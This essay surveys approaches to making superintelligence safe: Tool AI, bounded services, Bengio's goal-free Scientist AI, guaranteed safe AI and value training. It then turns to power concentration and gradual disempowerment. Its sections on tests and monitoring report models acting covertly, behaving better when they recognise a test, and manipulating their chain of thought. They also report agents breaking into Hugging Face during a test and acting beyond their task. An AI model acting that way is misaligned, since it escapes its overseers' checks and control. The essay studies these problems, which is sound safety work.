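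The moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments, which Paul Berg and his colleagues called for in 1974, is the best example of restraint that ended when it should. As far as anyone knows, everyone complied. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. But only a few laboratories had the technique then, and there was little money in it. That soon changed, and in 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of DNA that federal officials had not yet certified. AI developers in 2026 are much more like the insulin team than like Berg's group.

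A technical idea also helped the scientists at Asilomar agree. They proposed working with bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, so that an escape would matter much less, and the microbiologist Roy Curtiss had bred such a strain by 1976. AI developers have not agreed on a comparable safeguard for their models.

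## Systems designed to be safe

The weakened bacteria that Roy Curtiss bred after Asilomar could not make a substance that their cell walls need. Laboratories had to supply it, so a cell that escaped would almost certainly die, even if the staff were careless and nobody enforced the rules. People who think readiness depends mainly on design want something comparable for AI. Their argument has five premises:

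1. The danger of superintelligence comes from properties that engineers can identify.
2. Engineers can leave these properties out or limit them.
3. What remains is useful enough that people choose it.
4. Somebody can check that it is safe.
5. Others do not build the dangerous kind anyway.

Curtiss's bacteria met these conditions, but researchers found the strain slow and difficult to grow, and many used it only because federal guidelines required it for some experiments. Proposals for AI differ in what they limit and in how anyone would know that the limit holds.

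| Proposal | What the designers limit | What should show that it is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | The combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence | Safety requirements that get stricter with risk |
| Bounded services | The task, budget and lifetime of each system | Inspection of each service and its results |
| Scientist AI | Goals and the ability to act | A training method with one correct answer to each question |
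| Guaranteed safe AI | Any output that lacks a certificate | A proof, or a limit on the risk, based on a model of the world |
| Trained values | Nothing in the structure | Tests and monitoring |

Strictly speaking, a system that has only learned good values is not safe by design, because nothing in its structure rules out bad behaviour. But companies align their models today by teaching them good values, and the other proposals have to compete with that approach.

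### Tools and services

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. He would let companies build systems that lack at least one of these, which he calls Tool AI. Examples include a program that plays Go better than any human but does nothing else, and a self-driving car, which acts on its own but only on roads. He expects Tool AI to transform medicine and science while people stay in charge. To prevent the combination, he would cap the computing power used to train and run AI. He would also make developers of systems with all three properties pay for any harm those systems do, even if the developers were not at fault.

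The three properties are hard to keep apart. Companies make their models intelligent by training them on an enormous range of material, which also makes them general. Users can add autonomy later with a short program that carries out a chatbot's suggestions on a computer, reports the results back and prompts it for the next step. This turns the chatbot into an agent, a system that acts in pursuit of a goal. Whether a system is a tool therefore depends partly on what people connect it to. In March 2025, when Aguirre wrote, autonomy still lagged behind the other two properties, but companies were already spending heavily to close the gap.

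Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposes dividing the work among many specialised AI services instead. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argues that together they could do whatever a superintelligent agent could. In a drug company, one service might search the literature, another propose molecules and another predict their side effects, while people choose among the results. Each service gets a task, a budget and a deadline, and has no goals that extend beyond the task.

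The writer Gwern Branwen had already given the main economic objection in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Systems that can choose which data to look at and which experiments to run should learn faster than systems that wait for instructions, and customers will pay not to supervise them. A drug company that made its staff approve every step its AI took would work more slowly than one that didn't. Services that exchange work might also act together in ways nobody planned, even if each is harmless.

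An AI system can be dangerous without being an agent. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues, who design drugs with AI, reported that they had changed their software to reward predicted toxicity instead of penalising it. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that it scored as potentially lethal, including the nerve agent VX. The program was narrow, had no plans and did what its users asked. Aguirre can reply that society already knows how to govern this kind of risk, for instance by controlling the chemicals needed to make nerve agents. That seems right for VX, but it means that safety depends on institutions as well as on the design of the system.

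### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, and his colleagues propose building an AI that understands the world without wanting anything in it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI can escape human control only if it has intelligence, goals and the means to act. Someone with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but almost completely paralysed, may have intelligence and goals but be unable to act on them. Removing one of the three should be enough to prevent escape, but the proposal limits both goals and the means to act in case one safeguard fails. The resulting "Scientist AI" only estimates how likely a statement is to be true.

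It has two parts. A world model proposes theories about what causes what, and gives each theory a weight:

weight ∝ 2^(−*L*) × P(data | theory).

Here *L* is the length of the theory in bits, and the last term is the probability the theory gave to the observed data. Short theories that fit the data well get the most weight. The other part, the inference machine, is a neural network. It takes a question and a possible answer and estimates the answer's probability, averaging over the theories by weight.

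The network can train on imaginary cases that the world model generates. Bengio and colleagues compare this to Go, where the rules are short but no computer can play perfectly. Programs became superhuman by playing huge numbers of games against themselves under those rules. If the same approach works for science, the system would need much less real data than a chatbot.

A chatbot learns to continue text, including text by people who are lying or mistaken. Scientist AI would treat a sentence as evidence that somebody wrote it, and would consider both the truth of the claim and the writer's motives as possible causes. The training method has a single best answer to each well-posed question, so more computing power should bring the system closer to that answer. Scientists could also ask the system which experiment would best distinguish between competing theories, and then run it themselves.

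A system designed without goals might still acquire them. For example, a system trained to be accurate over the long run might score best by making the world more predictable. Bengio and colleagues propose to avoid this by training on fixed data, so that the system's effects on the world can't improve its score.

A forecast can also cause the outcome it predicts. If a trusted system predicts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and make it fail. If the system predicts that the bank will survive, they may leave their money in, and the bank will survive. Either forecast would be accurate, so the system could choose the outcome. The proposed remedy is to ask the system what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. This removes the choice but makes the forecast less useful, because depositors who read it may act differently from what it assumed.

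A theory might also contain a hidden agenda. Bengio and colleagues reply that an agenda takes extra bits to write down, and every ten extra bits divide a theory's weight by 1,024. But this assumes that the agenda is added to an honest theory. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested in 2016 that some short theories might describe worlds whose inhabitants predict our data correctly in order to gain influence over us. Such a theory might not be longer than the honest one. Bengio and colleagues cite his argument and accept that the threat needs more research.

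It is harder to prevent someone from deliberately turning Scientist AI into an agent. They could ask it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carry out the answer, feed in the result and ask again. Bengio and colleagues admit that this would work. They propose using another copy of the system to block dangerous questions and answers, and they say that security, regulation and treaties are needed too. Someone who stole the weights could run the system without the blocking copy. The design therefore mainly protects against accidents, provided the people who have the system want it to stay a predictor.

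How well it would perform is also unknown. By early 2025, researchers had tried the underlying methods only on short, specialised theories, using networks much smaller than frontier models. That June, Bengio set up a non-profit, LawZero, with about $30 million to develop the idea. In the meantime, he and his colleagues propose adapting existing models to check agents' planned actions and block those that are too risky. The checker would have to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so it would have to stay close to the frontier.

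### One request, from start to finish

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking an AI's output rather than relying on understanding the AI itself, which may be impossible. A specification defines acceptable effects mathematically, a world model predicts the output's effects, and a verifier either proves that the output meets the specification or calculates an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't. Ordinary testing can find failures but can't show that none remain. OpenAI spent months testing ChatGPT, and users got round its restrictions within a day. Engineers once had the same trouble with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but better theory eventually brought the rate below 0.4 per cent a decade.

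Suppose a hospital asks for a drug that blocks an enzyme some dangerous bacterium needs. With invented figures, the request might go like this:

1. Regulators and doctors write the specification. The drug may cause serious liver damage in no more than 1 patient in 1,000, and it must not be poisonous enough to use as a weapon.
2. A neural network proposes a molecule.
3. The world model predicts what the molecule does in the body. Two theories fit the existing data. One, with a weight of 0.9, implies that the drug harms 1 patient in 10,000. The other, with a weight of 0.1, implies that the liver turns the drug into a poison, which harms 1 patient in 50.
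4. The verifier combines them: 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.02 ≈ 0.0021. This is about twice the limit, so it blocks the molecule.
5. Chemists test the molecule on liver cells and find no poison, a result 20 times as likely under the harmless theory. The weight of the harmful theory falls to about 0.006 and the overall risk to about 0.0002.
6. The verifier releases the molecule for clinical trials, along with a certificate that lists the specification, the theories and the data behind the decision.

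A system that kept only the best-fitting theory would have approved the drug at step 4. A stricter verifier might require the drug to be safe according to every plausible theory. Even after the liver test, it would still block the drug unless a weight of 0.006 was too small for a theory to count as plausible. That rule is safer, but it could stop most new drugs, because someone can nearly always think of a way a new substance could do harm. Either way, people have to choose the limit, and the certificate lets outsiders see and challenge their choice.

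### What a proof leaves out

The certificate covers only what is in the specification. In 1957 a German company began selling thalidomide, a sedative that was almost impossible to fatally overdose on. The drug caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children, which a proof that overdoses were not fatal would not have ruled out.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, which means having none, to level 7, a complete statement of everything people might want in every situation. Engineers routinely write useful specifications for aircraft controllers, but nobody knows how to write one for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Approximate specifications can also fail, because a powerful system will search for outputs that satisfy the wording but not the intent. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that nearly every approach has to specify somehow what the AI should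 do. They suggest using AI to criticise draft specifications and find cases where two drafts conflict. They would start with easier problems, such as building DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

Another objection is that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues say the model doesn't have to predict everything. For example, a self-driving car's model could let a pedestrian move in any direction at up to running speed, and the proof would have to hold whatever the pedestrian did. They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, an accurate enough model of the world must be possible. But a good general can win a war by noticing and correcting mistakes, without a model that covers everything that might go wrong. An AI might do the same, and any model it did have might be unreadable.

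A safety proof also gives a weaker guarantee for longer tasks. If the model has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers *n* steps holds in the real world with probability at least 0.999^*n*, which is 90 per cent for 100 steps and 37 per cent for 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest authorising systems for short periods and watching for signs that the model is wrong. They also suggest having a simple backup ready to take over, since switching off a car's controller on a motorway would not be safe.

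The verifier has probably come furthest since 2024, when Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that AI would learn to write formal proofs at an expert level. The Lean proofs that accompany many of OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts suggest that it now can in mathematics. But a mathematical conjecture is already precise, whereas a claim such as "this drug is safe" would first have to be made so. Yu (2026), in the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, warns that accurate predictions do not make a world model safe, because errors can also come from the sensors, the system's memory, its planning or later updates. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents could learn models that software can check formally. It cites research in which the error of a simplified, learned model can be measured, but nobody has yet shown that the research programme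 it proposes works for an open-ended system.

### Grown, then trained

Frontier models are much harder to take apart. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that AI is "grown more than designed". Developers repeat a simple adjustment an enormous number of times, then study the result much as neuroscientists study a brain. Pachocki, who oversees this work as OpenAI's chief scientist, says that the results of large training runs sometimes surprise his researchers and become harder to interpret as models grow more capable. This is a problem for the idea that engineers can leave out dangerous properties, because they didn't deliberately choose most of the properties a model has.

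Pachocki distinguishes two kinds of alignment. Goal alignment means the AI tries to accomplish the task it is given. Value alignment means it holds general principles and acts reasonably on them, even when its instructions conflict or the situation is new. If a hospital asks an AI to cut costs, goal alignment makes it try to do so, and value alignment keeps it from closing the intensive care unit to save money, even if nobody has ruled that out. Pachocki thinks value alignment matters more in the long run.

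Companies train values into AI models in two main ways. In one, a grader, usually another AI, scores the model's behaviour against written principles while the model learns to complete tasks. This works well in typical cases but depends on which situations the training covered. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, the limits they had learned carried over only partly. They respected a limit on manipulating people but took other actions outside the scope of their task.

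The other method relies on what the model learns from text. Developers can add examples of good conduct to the training data or steer the model towards the better-behaved characters in that data. Pachocki worries that if developers then train the model hard enough on very difficult goals, it can learn to twist its good-sounding reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal. He thinks this probably happened in recent security incidents involving another company's model.

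*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* examines a more general version of this worry. Training might give an AI a mix of strange drives that happen to earn rewards, and these might lead to catastrophe once the AI is more powerful or meets something unfamiliar. But strange drives aren't necessarily dangerous. People trust guide dogs with their lives, even though a dog's motives are not very human. The comparison is limited, though, because dogs have been bred for thousands of years and a guide dog's owner could overpower it.

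### What tests and monitoring can show

Training sometimes changes a model's behaviour substantially. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, taught OpenAI's o3 model principles against acting covertly, for example by withholding information that its user would want. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* reported that covert actions fell from 13 per cent of test runs to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, and models behaved better when they recognised this. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests.

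That makes the developers' more recent claims hard to judge. Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was "significantly better aligned" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but his essay gives no figure. The company was assessing its own product, and Astra could often detect that it was in a test. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that alignment can get worse from one version to the next, so a good result for one model is limited evidence about its successor. Pachocki thinks no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

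Monitoring ought to help where tests fall short, because it can continue after a model is released. OpenAI has relied mainly on reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The company tries to reward only the model's results rather than its reasoning, because a model punished for writing down a bad plan might learn to stop writing it down. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it hid the chain of thought from users, mainly to avoid pressure to make the reasoning presentable.

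Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less reliable because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI does have to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can solve harder problems without writing anything down. He hopes to combine the written reasoning with direct monitoring of activity inside the network. He expects doubts about monitoring to increasingly hold back AI progress.

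The decline in what companies can observe matters because, as Pachocki says, nobody has a satisfactory theory of how training carries over to new situations. He doubts that researchers will find one soon without help from more powerful AI. Guaranteed safe AI would offer a proof with stated assumptions, while companies that train values have only their observations to rely on. This reliance is the weakest point in the current approach, and better behaviour in tests doesn't fix it.

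### What design superintelligence would have

All of these methods depend on assumptions about how superintelligence will work. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) is a report by fourteen researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind. It describes four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, and more than one could happen at once.

| Route | What it would mean for safe design |
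|---|---|
| Larger versions of present systems | Present methods still apply, if they work on stronger models |
| A new kind of AI | Methods tied to present systems, such as reading a chain of thought, may stop working |
| Large groups of AI agents | Checking each agent separately may miss what the group does |
| AI that improves AI | The designers may themselves be AI systems |

The routes come from the paper, and the consequences in the right-hand column follow from how each safety method works. The paper describes the likely design of human-level AI as clearer than ever "(but not certain)", and is less definite about what comes after it. So nobody can yet say which design superintelligence would have, or even whether it would be a single system.

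The theory they start from is more definite, but it describes an ideal agent that no computer could run. One of them, Marcus Hutter, worked it out in 2000. The agent predicts the future by considering every possible explanation of its data, giving simpler ones more weight, and then chooses the actions that should bring the most reward. The predicting half is close to what Bengio and colleagues want to build, so in theory engineers can separate understanding from goals, as Bengio's group claims. But the theory also shows that a very good predictor would need little added to become an agent.

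Guaranteed safe AI is less affected by this uncertainty, since its verifier checks outputs regardless of what produced them. Scientist AI would avoid some of it by specifying its own design. The approach of training values into a model and then reading its reasoning is the most affected, because it depends on the model reasoning in words.

### Whether the safe kind wins

Even if one of these designs works, people still have to prefer it, and checking has drawbacks. If one action in a million is harmful and the checker wrongly blocks 1 per cent of harmless actions, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms for every harmful action. A company with impatient customers would be tempted to make the checker less sensitive. The checker also has to be as capable as the agent, so running it on every action could add a lot to the computing bill.

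Dalrymple and colleagues reply that much of this work has to be done only once. With good specifications and a verifier in place, checking the next system should take much less work, whereas ordinary safety tests have to be run again for every model. Certificates could also help rivals who distrust one another, because each could check that the other's system met an agreed standard. In science, using a system without goals may sacrifice little, because mathematicians need proofs and chemists need predictions, and neither has to let the AI act on its own. But a company that wants AI to run its sales department needs a system that does act on its own.

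The assumption that others will not build dangerous AI gets weaker over time, because AI is getting cheaper to train and run. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a given AI task falls at least fourfold a year. Either every organisation that can afford a dangerous system has to prefer a safe alternative, or something has to stop those that don't. Aguirre relies on caps and liability to restrain them. Bengio and colleagues say that only global coordination can end the race, though they hope countries will find it easier to agree to restraint if they can have most of the benefits of AI without building agents.

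In *Intelligence Sequencing* (2025), Andy Williams makes the more extreme claim that the order in which different kinds of intelligence appear settles the outcome. He contrasts AGI with decentralised collective intelligence, meaning networks of people and machines that solve problems together without anyone in charge. He argues that whichever comes first attracts money, users and further research until the other can no longer catch up. If AGI comes first, he expects a few organisations to monopolise it, and he thinks aligning it afterwards would come too late to change that.

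History offers some support for a milder version. The US Navy chose water-cooled reactors for its submarines in the 1950s, and that experience helped the same type dominate nuclear power stations, although engineers had promising alternatives. Williams makes the stronger claim that the choice becomes irreversible. This is still a hypothesis, which he proposes testing with simulations and historical studies. But Britain built gas-cooled reactors for decades and then switched to the water-cooled type.

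Even the milder version is a problem for safe designs, because companies are already selling agents and training the next ones. If Scientist AI or guaranteed safe AI arrives later, it will have to displace products that customers have organised their work around. Its developers could improve their chances by first selling it as a check on those agents, which is roughly what Bengio and colleagues plan to do.

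## What a well-behaved system leaves unsolved

Suppose safe designs prevail, and engineers build a superintelligence that does exactly what its owner tells it, never deceives anyone and has no self-interested goals. Identical copies go to an autocrat, to each of ten competing firms, and to the government of a democracy with slow courts.

### One system, three owners

Even a dictator depends on soldiers, police officers and clerks, and any of them can refuse an order. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament building. Its officers refused, and the coup soon collapsed. An autocrat with obedient drones and an automated civil service no longer depends on people who can refuse, which is why *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists loyal automated armies among the ways AI could entrench a dictatorship. What's missing is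 a divided command, in which the system uses force only when a court or legislature confirms the order. This rule should be in place before machines replace the soldiers. Autocrats rarely accept such rules, so foreign suppliers of chips and software might have to insist on one.

The ten firms have a different problem. Suppose each can skip a safety check. Skipping it saves the firm £3 million but makes accidents more likely, which costs each of the ten firms, including itself, £1 million. A firm that skips the check therefore gains £2 million whatever the others do. If all ten skip it, each saves £3 million but loses £10 million, leaving it £7 million worse off than if none had. An obedient adviser, asked how to raise one firm's profit, would correctly recommend skipping the check. It might add that a binding agreement would be better for everyone, but its owner can't bind the other nine.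 A regulator could bind all ten by imposing a fine of more than £2 million for skipping the check.

In the democracy, people could be harmed without anyone intending it. Mitsuye Endo, an American citizen whom the US government had interned along with other Japanese Americans, petitioned for her release in July 1942. The Supreme Court did not rule in her favour until December 1944, 29 months later. A government with an obedient superintelligence could rewrite every benefit rule and reorganise every police force in an afternoon. If some of the changes were illegal, people might live under them for years before a court ruled against them. The democracy lacked a court that could suspend large automated changes within days and review them before they took effect. Its judges would need AI of their own to keep up. In early 2025, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse, British and American civil servants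 doing sensitive work could not easily use the best models available to the public.

An AI that serves an autocrat is dangerous because it obeys, so designers might prefer a system that refuses some orders. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what an AI instructed to obey both the US Constitution and the President should do when the President orders something that may be unconstitutional. If it refuses whenever it has slight doubts, the software company that built it takes over part of the Supreme Court's role in deciding what is constitutional. It could instead refuse only when it is certain, but then it would help with any coup that had a respectable legal argument behind it.

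### Challenges beyond takeover

MacAskill and Moorhouse call developments like these "grand challenges", meaning that how people handle them will strongly affect how good the future is. One is a takeover by misaligned AI, which perfect obedience prevents. The two also describe at least seven others, which they expect to arrive close together if AI compresses a century of progress into a decade.

Abundant research would produce new weapons as well as new medicines. By one estimate, one lethal insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a single large aircraft hangar, and building a swarm currently costs much less than defending against one. New technology can also make people more likely to use the weapons they already have. A nuclear state with a working missile shield could strike first without fearing retaliation, which gives its rivals a reason to attack before the shield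 is ready. Defences can improve too. Ultraviolet lamps can kill germs in indoor air, for example, but they only help if people install them in time.

Seizing power would take fewer people. Someone who controls the software of an automated army doesn't have to win over its officers, and an insider at the company that builds the software could hide instructions in it years beforehand. Economic power might also become concentrated without any plot. When an economy doubles every eight years, a country one year ahead of an otherwise identical rival is about 9 per cent richer. If growth accelerates until both economies double every year, the same one-year lead makes the leading country twice as rich.

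Whoever holds power might also keep it for much longer. Regimes change partly because supporters lose faith and successors have their own ideas, but a ruler could rely on exact copies of a loyal AI instead. MacAskill and Moorhouse also imagine treaties that machines enforce forever, even if both sides come to regret them, and believers who alter their own brains, or their children's, so that they can never lose their religion. Technologies like these lock in values, including mistaken ones.

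The AI systems might matter morally. Nobody knows what would make a machine conscious, and companies have commercial reasons to mislead people about whether their systems have feelings and what those feelings are. Customers want companions that seem to have feelings, while owners benefit if their systems say they are happy to serve. If the systems have interests, making them perfectly obedient may be part of the wrong done to them. But giving every copy a vote would let whichever system copied itself fastest decide elections. Few governments have started to consider this, though the Sentience Readiness Index is an attempt to score how prepared countries are.

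A country could dominate the others by expanding into space, without attacking anyone. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so industry elsewhere in the Solar System could eventually far exceed all industry on Earth. The first country to build it might stay ahead. Other stars raise the same problem on a larger scale. MacAskill and Moorhouse think settlers could defend a star system fairly easily, in which case whoever arrived first might keep it indefinitely.

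Competition affects all of these problems. Countries that cut corners on safety or ethics may grow faster, and more careful countries may then lower their standards to keep up. Blackmail also favours the reckless, because only a group that doesn't value its members' lives can credibly threaten to release a plague that would kill them.

People also need to agree on enough facts to deal with any of this. Once AI can argue for a falsehood as well as the best lawyers and advertisers, some people will believe more falsehoods, and others will protect themselves by refusing to be persuaded of anything, even the truth. MacAskill and Moorhouse nevertheless expect AI to improve public reasoning on balance. They cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, an effect that lasted a couple of months. But anyone who pays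 for AI could also use its persuasiveness to promote their own views, whether or not they are true.

The list is speculative, and some of these challenges may never arise. Even careful forecasters in 1925 would have missed most of the century's major problems. But an obedient system makes several of these challenges harder, because it does exactly what ambitious or careless owners ask.

### Losing influence without any disobedience

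Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that people could lose power even if no autocrat seizes it and every AI system does what the company or ministry using it wants. They call this process gradual disempowerment. Modern states have good reasons to look after their citizens, who pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Companies need workers and customers. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, each employer and ministry has a reason to replace people, and each replacement weakens the bargaining power of those who remain.

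Culture could drift in the same direction. A society whose beliefs made its members unable to work would once have gone hungry, which limited how harmful popular ideas could become. That limit disappears if machines grow the food, and machines may also write most of what people read. Each change makes the others easier. People used to AI officials object less when another ministry automates, and a state that needs no workers has less reason to listen to those objections.

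The researcher Tom Davidson thinks proponents of this argument overstate what it proves. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that when wages disappear, income still goes to the people who own the machines. He doesn't see why the heads of leading companies and governments would let themselves lose control when they have aligned AI to invest their money and warn them of trouble, and are few enough to strike a deal. He therefore expects power to become extremely concentrated among a few people, and guesses that if alignment is solved, humanity as a whole losing power is about a tenth as likely.

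Ownership might protect even the owners less than Davidson thinks, because it is a legal claim that the state has to enforce. Britain's tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has no say in how the government spends the money. The precedent also supports Davidson's view, though, because English kings lost their powers through conflict rather than drift. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and beheaded him. In any case, whether power ends up with machines or with a few hundred people makes little difference to someone who owns no shares.

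A sociological objection is that Kulveit and colleagues describe people who hardly fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out organised resistance and open conflict. He expects people to react to what they believe is coming, so the largest upheaval might come from the expectation of superintelligence, before it exists. He calls such a break a "social singularity".

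Jedlička is right that a smooth slide is unlikely. But resistance doesn't guarantee a good result, and its traditional methods depend on people being needed. A strike has no force against an employer with no workers, and soldiers can't refuse to fire after drones have replaced them. Resistance will have more success while people still have jobs they can refuse to do. The advantage of resisting early also weakens another of Davidson's arguments, that because the process is gradual, society can wait until it understands the problem and then use powerful AI to fix it.

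### Which problems can wait

Deferral often makes sense. If AI will soon find drugs far faster than people can, a chemist who searches for them by hand this year adds little. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this, but give several reasons why some problems can't wait:

- The challenge arrives before AI is good enough to help with it.
- The opportunity to deal with it closes early.
- People are already setting precedents that will last. The main treaty on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, and new agreements are likely by about 2027.
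- Help takes effect slowly, because treaties, elections and training take years even with perfect advice.
- People can agree on fair terms more easily while nobody knows who will come out ahead.

Most of this comes down to dates. Let *H* be the year when the people who must act can use superintelligent help, and *L* the number of years they then need to act on it. Let *C* be the year when the harm becomes possible, and *W* the year when the last good chance to prevent it passes. Waiting works only if

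*H* + *L* < min(*C*, *W*).

Suppose AI can start helping diplomats in year 5, a treaty takes three years to negotiate, and the weapon it would ban appears in year 7. If the diplomats wait for the AI, the treaty will come a year too late, however good the AI's advice is. If they start now, they will finish in year 3. Getting usable AI to them 18 months sooner would also work, which is why MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to remove the rules that keep officials from using it. People can sometimes delay the problem instead. For example, even a temporary ban on sending settlement probes beyond the Solar System would leave time to ask a superintelligence how to divide up other star systems.

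These tests give different results for nanotechnology and seizures of power. The relevant kind of nanotechnology is atomically precise manufacturing, which builds objects by guiding individual molecules into place. It could make medicines and computer chips, but also microbes that human immune systems would barely recognise.

| Test | Atomically precise manufacturing | Seizure of power using AI |
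|---|---|---|
| Does the challenge come early? | Probably not | Yes, since AI well short of superintelligence may be enough |
| Does the window close early? | No obvious reason to think so | Yes, since whoever wins also controls later systems |
| Are people setting precedents now? | Few that matter | Yes, on autonomous weapons |
| Does help take effect slowly? | Somewhat, since experts need training | Yes, since replacing leaders and passing laws takes years |
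| Are fair terms easier now? | Not clearly | Yes, since few people yet know they would gain |

MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that work on nanotechnology can mostly wait, though they would like a few people to become experts in case it affects other problems. Their conclusion depends on their forecast that nanotechnology will arrive late. If weaker AI made molecular factories possible earlier, they would have to count nanotechnology among the problems that need work now.

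The last test rests on a simple calculation. Suppose the United States has an 80 per cent chance of reaching superintelligence first, China has a 20 per cent chance, and the winner can take everything. They could instead agree in advance to split the gains 80 to 20. If each country values a share at its square root, because the first gains matter most, the deal is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, to China, while the gamble is worth 0.2. For the United States, the deal is worth √0.8, or about 0.89, and the gamble 0.8. Both therefore do better with the deal. But once the United States has won, it would get 0.89 from sharing and 1 from keeping everything, so it would have no selfish reason to share.

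That is a good argument for negotiating now, but the deal still has to bind the winner afterwards. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very hard, and suggest that AI could help, perhaps by running armies that verifiably obey the treaty. So the terms need to be agreed now, even though some of the enforcement may have to wait until AI can provide it. The argument also assumes that leaders prefer a safe share to a gamble, but a leader who cares only about dominating the other side would rather race.

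### Asking for advice and taking it

Many people who expect superintelligence think nearly everything depends on whether it is aligned. In their view, a misaligned system would take over and make all other preparation irrelevant, while an aligned one could solve the remaining problems, or at least tell people how. Davidson largely agrees. He thinks people are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent compared with what an aligned AI could be, and that refusing to let one make decisions might be a grave mistake, like leaving important choices to a ten-year-old.

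This is plausible if "aligned" means doing what is right by human standards, because such a system would refuse the autocrat and warn the ten firms. But then its designers must already have decided what is right and when the system may overrule its owner. If "aligned" means doing what the owner intends, the system helps only with the problems its owner wants to solve.

Someone therefore has to choose to ask for advice and then to take it. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that officials could already get better advice by listening to impartial experts, but choose advisers largely for loyalty, personal acquaintance and shared ideology. They could likewise choose an AI that flatters them. Davidson himself describes a world in which most customers prefer AI systems that play down bad news, companies supply them, and a shrinking minority pays for honest ones.

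Nearly everyone also has to follow the advice for it to solve a coordination problem. Nine of the ten firms might keep the safety check, as their advisers suggest. But if the tenth drops it, that firm gains £2 million and each of the others loses £1 million. The nine will soon question whether to keep theirs. The regulator is still necessary here, even though every firm has access to the same excellent advice.

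### Wisdom as the missing condition

On one view, the three owners lack wisdom, because they have a machine that can do almost anything and no good idea of what to ask for. In an essay series for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill separates surviving, which means avoiding catastrophes such as extinction, from flourishing, which means making the future good if humanity survives. He thinks the two deserve roughly similar priority. A perfectly safe future could still be a poor one if the people who shaped it had bad values and nobody could change it later.

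MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe and then take time to debate what a good society would be before doing anything irreversible. MacAskill now treats this as one version of a broader idea. Forethought calls it viatopia, a condition from which people can steer towards an excellent future without yet knowing what it looks like. He compares this to lost travellers climbing to higher ground before choosing a route.

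The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that a long reflection would need something like a world government to stop anyone from acting early. Such a government might never let the reflection end, and comfortable elites might be happy with that. The debate could also fail to converge. Much moral progress has come from people who fought for it, and the abolition of slavery owed as much to revolts and campaigns as to philosophers. Viatopia avoids some of these problems because it requires only that people keep their options open, but someone would still have to stop the first country or company that tried to close them off.

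Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about these questions for many years, doubts that people would recognise good answers if AI gave them. A mathematician can run a proof through Lean, and a chemist can test a molecule. Philosophy has no comparable check, and AI improves fastest where feedback is quick and easy to get. Dai therefore fears that if society pauses late, its AI will be much better at science and at manipulating people than at the questions the pause was meant to help answer. The AI might even set philosophy back by producing plausible but bad arguments, or by persuading people that their own bad ideas are good.

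He also thinks hardly anyone is working on the underlying problem of metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how to tell when it has gone well. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, he describes people who think the subject is important but have other priorities, and one who has an idea but is too busy to publish it. He writes that this is "pretty far from 'humanity has got this handled.'"

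The blogger Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful in *Can AI do philosophy?* He accepts that philosophical answers are generally unverifiable, but thinks it reasonably likely that AI could still do good philosophy. People already do some, since a philosopher can spot a contradiction or a hidden assumption without knowing the right answer. A system that reasons superbly about mathematics and science might be able to do the same. But the right way to reason about questions with checkable answers may not be right for other questions, as a reader objected in response to a post on Forethought's newsletter. The post had conceded this possibility but held that its proposal came about as close to right answers as anyone could get.

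Another possibility, raised in Dai's interview with Forethought, is that a good future might not require philosophers to agree if its institutions are well designed. Courts and legislatures already let people who disagree about justice live together, and let later generations overturn earlier decisions. Such a society can take time to recognise the best answer, as long as it keeps anyone from making a bad one permanent. This would be hardest in space, where the first settlers around a star may never be displaced.

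## Using AI to prepare for more capable AI

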